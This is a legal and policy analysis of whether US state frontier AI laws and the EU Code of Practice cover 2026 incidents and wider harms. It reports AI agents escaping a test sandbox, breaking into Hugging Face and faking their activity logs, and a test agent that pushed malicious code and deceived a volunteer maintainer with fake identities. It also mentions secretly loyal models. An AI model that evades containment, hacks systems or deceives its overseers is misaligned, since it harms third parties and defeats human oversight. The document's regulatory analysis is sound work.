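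Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. Harm from a catastrophic risk must reach the scale set in the definition of catastrophic risk, and both loss of control and tampering with model weights require death or bodily injury. They still would not apply if the agents had broken into ten more companies, as long as nobody was injured and the losses stayed under $1 billion.

### The deception clause

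The fourth kind of incident is the best argument that OpenAI was required to file a report, because it can apply without an injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

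Agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of a study by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. Falsifying a record that a supervisor might read is surely deceptive, while breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily involve deception.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. In the exclusion, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym measures skill at exploiting software. A model told to hack a practice target hasn't been told to falsify logs. Some of the agents' earlier conduct also happened during training runs, which aren't evaluations, though leaving a note for another agent isn't obviously deception.

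The condition about increased risk is harder to meet because the act doesn't specify a baseline. The attorney general could argue that agents able to break into a company and hide their activity make a billion-dollar attack more likely. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would support that argument. But a week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it could claim that this removed the danger. That claim is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the exploits, although the released version has safeguards that the test lacked.

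If the clause applies, OpenAI had 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Counting from July 20, when it linked the attack to its test, the deadline was August 4. A stricter reading would count from when staff first saw enough evidence of deception, which might have been earlier.

### What officials and developers said about reporting

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the act was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Snow spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so the evidence most relevant to the deception clause, about falsified logs, was not yet public. His office may have had other information.

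Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien concluded in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. They pointed out that even a reportable incident would produce little more than a summary.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, has been more cautious. At the August hearing she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. On December 7, her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) called it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, had met the threshold. Given the arguments about deception, this is a fairer description than Snow's. It is also a criticism of the law, since a company unsure whether it must report has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't have to.

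Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page with the reporting portal, lists what people can submit but doesn't explain the thresholds. Members of the public can also use the portal, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. A report is supposed to explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which makes it awkward for a company to report an incident that doesn't qualify.

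Senator Wiener told KQED after the attack that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047's duty to report unrequested autonomous behaviour didn't depend on deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the agents' conduct had increased the risk of a critical harm.

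#### Voluntary disclosure

The case for leaving the law alone is that the public found out anyway. OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection, two weeks before SB 53's deadline would have expired. It later published a technical report far more detailed than the "short and plain statement" the act requires, and the state would have kept that statement confidential. KQED reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A broad reporting duty might have added only paperwork, and fear of penalties might have made companies' reports less candid.

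But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI may not have been able to keep its role secret for long. Reuters reporting cited by Mission Local also tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta revealed further cases of unauthorised access only after OpenAI's announcement. A developer that kept a similar incident quiet has probably broken no reporting rule, provided nobody was hurt.

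A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although its staff had seen warning signs in May. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had responded. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

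Both companies involved have called for stricter rules. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. An executive at another AI company warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ziosi and her co-authors, who broadly support SB 53, also wrote that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

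#### Other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need a critical safety incident to act. He opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of September. The state sued OpenAI in November. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the rights of the community at large, and the claim doesn't depend on the number of casualties.

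Alabama has no frontier AI law, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena over the attack in August. The subpoena relies on a statute against deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. One of its sixteen requests is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. So an investigator can demand more information than SB 53's incident reports contain, but only after learning of an incident.

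SB 53's framework duties may also apply. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleging that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If OpenAI made those commitments in the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking them could violate the law even if no model had ever escaped.

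### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. In late July it was comparing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

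In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

This case fits nearly every part of the definition less well than the Hugging Face attack does. The agent attempted a cyberattack, but it didn't break out of anything, because AISI had given it internet access. It went beyond its task, which might count as evading the control of its "user", but AISI could still shut it down immediately. The lack of meaningful oversight is easier to show, because nobody was watching the runs live.

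The deception clause in SB 53 doesn't fit either, because it covers only deception of the model's developer. This agent used fake identities, deceived a stranger, and later edited its public activity to look harmless. Anthropic later called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, whoever is running them, so Anthropic might have had to report the attack during AISI's test if it had hurt someone. But a catastrophic risk has to arise from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, and the act doesn't count lending a model to an evaluator as deployment. A disaster during an outside test would therefore count as a catastrophic risk only if lending the model is part of developing it. It arguably is, since developers use the results to decide on safeguards.

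If the volunteer had accepted the code, whether Anthropic had to report the incident would have depended on who used the software. Anthropic would have had to report it if the code had disabled hospital equipment and injured one patient, provided the agent's conduct counted as loss of control. It probably would not have had to report $900 million in losses across a thousand businesses if nobody was injured.

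Faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task by permitted means, and AISI acknowledges that its choices made the behaviour easier. But the test conditions may not fully explain the attacks. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that the rate of attacks in replays did not fall when researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

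### The Binance theft

The Binance theft is the only one of the three events that passes the act's $1 billion severity threshold, with a loss six times that amount. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's own investigation described long preparation that included sham job interviews as well as the hijacking of an AI tool. Cryptocurrency counts as property under the act, and the theft meets the threshold without adding small losses together.

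The theft does not clearly fit any of the act's pathways. The act covers cyberattacks and theft by a model only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the hackers had planned this operation for months. The theft would have qualified if they had released an agent running on a frontier model and left it to rob the exchange by itself.

The other category that might apply is evading control, because Binance lost control of its own AI tool. But it lost control to other people, which raises the same difficulty as a jailbreak. If a court counted this as evasion by the model, many ordinary computer break-ins would also count as loss of control.

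How much the tool mattered is also uncertain. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said. "It is that the victim did." The model's developer could deny having materially contributed if the hackers could have managed without the tool. But if the tool enabled a step that nothing else would have, its contribution was material, even though that step was only one of many.

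Even if the definition did apply, Binance wouldn't have to report anything under SB 53, because the duty falls on frontier developers. The developer of the underlying model would have to report if that was a frontier model, but it might first learn from the news that its model was involved.

### How common human-directed attacks are

Unlike the Binance hackers, who took over their victim's AI, many attackers use their own. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

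According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't separate them from the rest.

These warnings show how often people use AI to hack, but not how often the human-oversight condition is the only thing keeping a case outside the state laws. Most of the attacks surely cause far less than $1 billion in losses, and many use open models that may fall below the compute threshold. Some attackers may also leave their agents unsupervised long enough to meet the oversight condition.

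SB 53's cyber pathway covers only unsupervised attacks. This condition matters more for what developers must do before an incident, because the law doesn't clearly require a company to assess how much its model would help a human team attack a power grid. Leading companies test for this, as their own policies promise, but a company that stopped might face no penalty in California.

Covino and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, revealed in November 2025, in which Claude executed most of the operations autonomously while people provided direction and oversight. On that description, even a billion-dollar attack run the same way would probably fall outside the cyber pathway because of this limited human involvement. The model would still be dangerous because it saves labour, with attackers perhaps needing only a few people to supervise work that once took a large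 team.

One reason to leave such attacks to other laws is that hacking is already a crime, and California's breach rules require hacked companies to disclose certain data losses. The British agency also said the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That assessment supports the business coalition's 2025 argument that help with ordinary hacking adds little danger.

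The argument is weaker for models like OpenAI's Astra, which can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A victim's breach report also contains little information about the model used in the attack, and the victim may not be able to identify that model. The developer is better placed to notice that someone is using one customer's account to attack forty companies.

### The same events under EU rules

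The results differ under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A signatory must report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. The rule doesn't require an injury or a billion-dollar loss, and it applies whether or not a person was supervising the model.

The Hugging Face attack easily fits the legal wording. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by July 20, so an initial report would have been due by July 25. The British test probably doesn't qualify, because the volunteer rejected the code and no serious breach followed, but Anthropic should still consider this near miss when it looks for systemic risks. The Binance theft would qualify if the hijacked tool ran on a signatory's model covered by the EU's systemic-risk rules, since indirect involvement is enough. The five-day reporting period would start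 only once the provider found out.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission has already taken up the incidents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

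Timing may complicate a case about the Hugging Face attack. The duties applied in July, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2. It might find it easier to penalise a failure that continued after that date, such as an unfiled report.

#### The research exemption

The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the incidents fall outside the AI Act. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and the company was testing it when the attack began. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it doesn't readily apply to an escape.

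The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Its agents took part in the intrusion and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which no customer could buy. But if removing the safeguards made a released model into a new one, providers could exempt any model from the Act by switching off its safeguards.

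Other parts of the Act suggest that legislators meant it to apply before release. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development. Neither point overrides an explicit exemption, but both make it less likely that legislators wanted no oversight of a model before its release.

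The answer matters beyond these two investigations because developers usually run their most dangerous tests before release, with safeguards off, on models more capable than any the public can use. If the exemption covers all such tests, a company could have five days to report a serious breach involving a released model, but no duty under the Act to report the same breach by a stronger, unreleased one.

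## Harms that the lists leave out

The incidents of 2026 all involved hacking, which the definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law at least mentions. The definition lists no pathway for other harms that people attribute to AI. For some of these harms, the table shows why the definition excludes them, how the EU's Code of Practice treats them, and which other law comes closest to covering each one.

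| Harm | Obstacles in the state definition | EU Code of Practice | Closest other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | No pathway; no deaths or property loss | Compulsory | EU Digital Services Act |
| Suicide and mental illness linked to chatbots | No pathway; many separate incidents | "Public mental health" is an example; one death is reportable | Companion-chatbot laws and tort |
| Discrimination | No pathway; a lost job offer is not property | An example; breaches of equality law are reportable | Civil-rights law |
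| Mass surveillance | No pathway; lawful federal activity excluded | Privacy is an example | Privacy law and EU bans on some practices |
| Seizing or entrenching power | Usually no pathway; lawful federal activity excluded | "Concentration of power" is an example | Criminal and constitutional law |
| Job loss | No pathway; wages are not property; no single incident | "Economic security" is the nearest example | Rules on notice of layoffs |
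| Financial instability | Usually no pathway; lost equity value excluded | "Economic security" is an example | Financial regulation |

### Political manipulation

Chatbots can change political opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to them. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of earlier campaign advertisements. In *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

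It is harder to tell how much of this happens outside experiments. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that people were already using AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. Nieman Lab reported that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections that November, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Some of those campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage, so the total doesn't measure manipulation.

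The state definition doesn't cover a campaign of lies to voters, even if a model runs all of it unsupervised. Such a campaign need not cause deaths or loss of property, and lying to voters isn't one of the listed crimes.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. It also includes "democratic processes" among its examples of further risks, though the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) says the Code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation. The comment welcomes the manipulation requirement but calls its wording too vague. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, the AI Act's negotiators warned of a different danger, that the providers of leading models might themselves adopt extreme political positions. If a provider slanted a popular chatbot's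 answers, this would probably count as manipulation under the Code, but the same company would be assessing the risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and algorithms, including risks to elections, and to take reasonable measures against them (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). This duty falls on the service that spreads a message. The developer whose model generated the message has no such duty unless its own service qualifies. The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions, but only if they are at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

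American law covers less. Several states restrict deceptive deepfakes of candidates, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws, one because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms and the other on free-speech grounds. Even a duty to test for manipulation and publish the results might face a challenge, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. American legislators therefore have a constitutional reason to leave persuasion out, even if companies measure it.

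### Suicide and mental illness linked to chatbots

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to around 1.2 million people. That is an estimate of how many people in crisis talk to the chatbot, not how many it harms, and its answers may have kept some of them alive.

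Evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. There is also some evidence about companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. Bengio and colleagues reported that these apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of those users showed increased loneliness and reduced social engagement.

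#### The "single incident" problem

Suppose a chatbot contributes to sixty suicides in a year. *California SB 53* (2025) covers more than fifty deaths only if they all arise "from a single incident", and deaths in different homes after different conversations look like separate incidents. The attorney general would have to argue that the incident was something earlier and larger, such as a single update that made the model encourage delusions.

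Courts have faced a similar question in insurance cases, because many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". They often count causes, so one defective product with a thousand victims may be one occurrence. But after September 11, 2001, courts treated the destruction of the World Trade Center as one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others. The frontier laws don't define "incident", so a judge could count one incident or several.

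Even if the suicides met the "single incident" requirement, they would fall outside the definition because they fit none of its pathways. In California, encouraging a suicide is a separate crime and not normally murder. Legislators who deleted "single incident" would still have to add a pathway to cover the suicides.

The duty to report incidents comes closer to covering these deaths, because a loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The attorney general could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that coaches a teenager towards suicide against the developer's rules. The developer would answer that it could still correct the model or switch it off, and this is probably the better reading of "loss of control".

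#### Other rules on chatbots

The EU Code lets signatories decide whether a risk to public mental health is systemic, but whatever they decide, they must report even a single death or serious harm to one person's mental health. They may combine similar incidents in one report and must include any connected patterns they have noticed, so the AI Office could recognise sixty suicides as a series.

American states have also acted on this harm outside their frontier laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar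 law, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

Families can also sue under tort law, which does not require multiple deaths. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, including claims that the app was a defective product.

### Discrimination and mass surveillance

The first International AI Safety Report found clear evidence of bias, but the second doesn't cover it. Bengio and colleagues limited the second report to risks that arise at the frontier, and left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other assessments. The omission is therefore not evidence that bias has become less of a problem.

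A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, shows the possible scale of discrimination through such tools. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over forty pursue an age-discrimination claim together. Workday said in its filings that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. The applicants still had to prove bias. The case doesn't depend on a frontier model, which supports the argument that this danger isn't specific to the most advanced systems.

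Discrimination isn't one of the crimes in the state definition, and a job offer that somebody never received isn't usually property. If a frontier model unfairly rejected a million job applicants, costing them $5 billion in wages, the harm would therefore not meet the definition.

Civil-rights law covers such a case. Federal law bans hiring discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, whatever tool the employer uses, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI explicitly. But enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without intent. Biased models usually discriminate this way. Applicants can still sue if they find out that a model rejected them.

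Evidence about surveillance is mostly anecdotal. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. The concern is that governments, which have long been able to collect more messages than their staff could read, can now use models to read the rest.

Surveillance alone does not cause the kinds of injury or property damage that the state laws count. The exclusion for lawful federal activity also means that developers have no duty to assess the risk when federal surveillance is legal, as officials have argued it is when the government buys location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The targets of legal surveillance may also have no remedy, whereas targets of illegal surveillance can go to court.

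The EU's prohibitions are stricter. The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. But it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European intelligence agencies have an exemption too.

### Seizing or entrenching power

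The evidence for this danger is almost entirely theoretical. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in April 2025 that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, and that AI could replace them. They also warned that someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to one person.

Bengio and colleagues treat secret loyalty as a form of tampering, which means interfering with a model's development to change how it later behaves. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has shown that this would work in practice. Some experts expect security measures to prevent it.

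SB 53 partly covers this threat. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders or outsiders, so they have to consider a rogue engineer. But the requirement wouldn't cover a modification that the chief executive authorised. The pathway for evading control has the same gap, because a model that secretly serves the company's leaders hasn't evaded the company's control, though one that serves the engineer arguably has. Even the engineer's plot would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses.

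A government that used models to entrench itself would be even harder to cover. Officials might use a model to identify their opponents, select them for tax audits and draft the paperwork, with a person approving every step. None of the listed pathways covers this, and if the officials were federal and stayed within their legal powers, the exclusion would also apply. A violent takeover, however, might be covered. For example, if federal drones running on a frontier model killed sixty protesters without meaningful human oversight, the exclusion would protect the developer only if the killings were lawful.

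The EU's definition of systemic risk covers risks specific to very capable models. Concentration of power meets this condition better than discrimination does, since only a very capable model could replace a civil service. The Code also treats a few actors' ability to cause disproportionate harm as a reason to consider a risk systemic. But the definition also requires that the risk can spread through the value chain, and a company that used its own model to gain power would not need to spread the risk that way. Providers can therefore cite this condition as a reason to leave the danger out.

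Sedition and bribery are already crimes, and competition law limits some private power. These laws work only while prosecutors and courts remain independent, so they are least useful against a successful attempt to seize power. They also don't require a developer to check its models for hidden loyalties.

### Job loss and financial instability

Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Newer studies generally agree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada, however,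 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

Job losses caused by AI are hard to fit into the definition, because wages that somebody would have earned are not property and a slow decline in hiring is not a single incident. It is also unclear what the model would have to do to meet the definition, since it would only be doing the work an employer gave it. The closest law is the federal requirement that large employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, which doesn't help graduates who can't get hired.

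Financial instability comes closer to being covered. The state laws exclude lost equity value, so if a trading model set off a crash that erased $500 billion in share values, none of that loss would count. Losses on bonds or bank deposits might count. If the model had kept trading after its user ordered it to stop, the definition could apply because the model would have evaded that user's control. A model that ruined a bank while following instructions would fit none of the definition's pathways. Financial regulators can act against the bank but generally don't supervise the company that built the model.

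The EU Code mentions economic security but not employment. Job loss depends heavily on a model's capability, because a better model can replace more workers, though a provider could argue that it also depends on what employers decide.

### Where other law gives little help

In the United States, no law provides an effective basis for acting against gradual job loss, lawful surveillance, or the entrenchment of power by lawful means, and laws on political manipulation are weak. In the EU, the Code covers manipulation, but a provider can rule out the other three harms after considering them.

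Even where other laws work well, they usually bind someone other than the developer, such as the employer under civil-rights law or the platform under the Digital Services Act. SB 243 can require a developer that runs its own chatbot to publish its suicide protocol. But none of these laws requires a frontier developer to assess the harm across every use of its model before release, as SB 53 requires for bioweapons.

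### Comparing the evidence

Researchers know very little about what attackers could achieve with AI models' help in developing biological weapons, though they know a lot about what the models can explain. Bengio and colleagues report that models can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but they found it difficult to judge how far material barriers still stop people from obtaining such weapons. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop them.

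One of the few direct experiments found little uplift from language models. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

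Evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, but five months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

For most of the omitted harms, the evidence that they already occur is better than it is for the listed ones. Courts have heard from bereaved families and rejected job applicants, and experiments have measured political persuasion by AI. The seizure of power is an exception, because the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for bioweapons. For the other omitted harms, the main uncertainty is how much of the harm AI causes. A company may hire fewer graduates because of interest rates rather than AI, and a suicidal user might have died even without using a chatbot.

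Comparing expected harms requires probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people were 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and chatbots' effect on suicide could plausibly be as large. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and it would be much easier to defend putting bioweapons first. The evidence is too weak to rule out either probability.

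### The case for a short list

Supporters of the state laws emphasise irreversible catastrophes. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen calls for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". A government can study biased hiring software and correct it, but it can't wait for several AI-assisted pandemics to learn how they happen. Irreversibility is a good reason to include bioweapons, but it would also justify including the entrenchment of power, which may be just as hard to reverse. It is a poor reason to include a billion-dollar theft, since the victim can often recover the money or claim on insurance.

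Anthropic and OpenAI gave testability as a reason for their own short lists, and OpenAI dropped persuasion after adopting criteria that included testability. Manipulation is awkward to test because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, realistic experiments raise ethical problems and developers would have to define "manipulation". But the Lin and Hackenburg experiments measured persuasion in real people, and the states kept nuclear weapons on their list despite similar problems with testing.

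The Code's chairs wanted its duties limited to dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the recitals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, other EU laws complement the Code. In California, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote that existing authorities might be able to address some harms without new AI-specific powers. This argument is convincing for discrimination and companion chatbots but fails for lawful surveillance and gradual job loss. The group itself recommended reviewing existing powers for gaps.

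Supporters can also argue that a longer list of harms loses support. Their better evidence is the California business coalition's campaign to narrow individual items in SB 53. The failure of more ambitious bills is weaker evidence, because those bills were stricter about what companies had to do and neither listed many more harms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and MultiState reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced it.

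Ziosi and her co-authors defend SB 53 more modestly, as "a critical first step" that produces evidence for later laws. But a law that requires evidence only about listed dangers won't produce much evidence about the others.

### The case for a broader list

Critics object that the companies shaped the list. The Dutch organisation ALLAI argues in its *GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code's frameworks and reports "effectively formalise existing industry practices", and names the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also complains that the drafters held several closed-door workshops with providers late in the drafting. The objection is stronger against the method than against the choice of dangers, because governments had their own reasons to worry about weapons, and the EU kept manipulation as a compulsory risk category after OpenAI had dropped it. ALLAI itself welcomed the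 greater attention that the final Code gives to fundamental rights.

Nobody seems to have measured whether required tests draw resources away from better-evidenced risks, as Hugging Face feared. A company can't simply reassign its virologists to study hiring bias, but it can change whom it recruits, and when its budget shrinks it is more likely to cut voluntary tests than required ones. Hugging Face also warned that assessing a model without its context might handle the better-evidenced risks badly. That warning partly supports leaving those risks off the lists, since an employer can often test for bias in its own hiring better than the developer can.

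The most serious objection is that a definition that depends on one large incident can't cover harm that accumulates gradually, however large the total becomes. In their letter, the AI Act's negotiators warned of such consequences for the economy and democracy, "especially as businesses and people start to use AI more widely". Defenders of the list can reply that a reporting duty needs an identifiable event, and that nobody can report a one-percent fall in hiring as an incident.

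Companies could instead report what they learn from monitoring how people use their models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on July 17, 2026, the EU's AI Office and a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed how such information could support the signatories' risk assessments. OpenAI voluntarily published one example, its estimate of suicidal conversations. The three state frontier laws would not require a developer to disclose a similar estimate, even if it doubled every month.

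## How the lists can be changed, and the bills that would change them

A legislature would have to pass another bill to add manipulation, chatbot suicides or job loss to an American frontier law. California's lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, 2026, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Two of them, AB 1 and SB 27, deal with catastrophic risk at frontier developers. Both respond to escapes by AI agents that summer and address the automation of AI research, a danger missing from SB 53.

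### Who can amend each list

SB 53 requires a yearly review, but the review doesn't have to cover the list of dangers. Under Section 22757.14, in the text held by AGORA, California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The department must take into account whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check, then send recommendations to the legislature. It could propose a lower compute threshold, but nothing requires it to consider whether a conventional bomb that injures 60 people should count as a catastrophe.

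The advocacy group ARI criticised even this limited review. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complained that the law "lacks updateability" and proposed that a federal law let agencies set and enforce formal standards. ARI suggested that those standards could draw on best practices from industry commitments, in which case company policies would still shape them.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents to the federal government instead of the state. The federal rules must be meant to address catastrophic risk and must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The office can't use this power to add a danger to the law's list.

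If New York's new office issued a rule declaring election manipulation a catastrophic risk, a developer could argue convincingly that the rule contradicted the statute. Illinois's definition is also in a statute, which agency rules cannot override. Both states copied California's words into their own laws, so an amendment in California would not change either law.

The EU's list is easier to revise. The AI Office can organise a review of the Code of Practice without new legislation, although a company could decline to sign the new version. A provider can also add a fifth risk to its own list at any time. Only the EU's legislators can change the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition is already broad enough to include most of the omitted harms.

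Legislators who let officials amend AI laws have mostly let them change numbers. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency adjust the bill's own. One reason is that an agency can use data to identify frontier models, but whether mass unemployment counts as a catastrophe is a political choice. The AI Act also lets the Commission add uses to its high-risk list, which already includes recruitment software, if they fall within the areas already listed and are at least as risky as the existing uses. A state could let its agency add to a list of catastrophic risks under similar limits.

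### Automated AI research as a legal category

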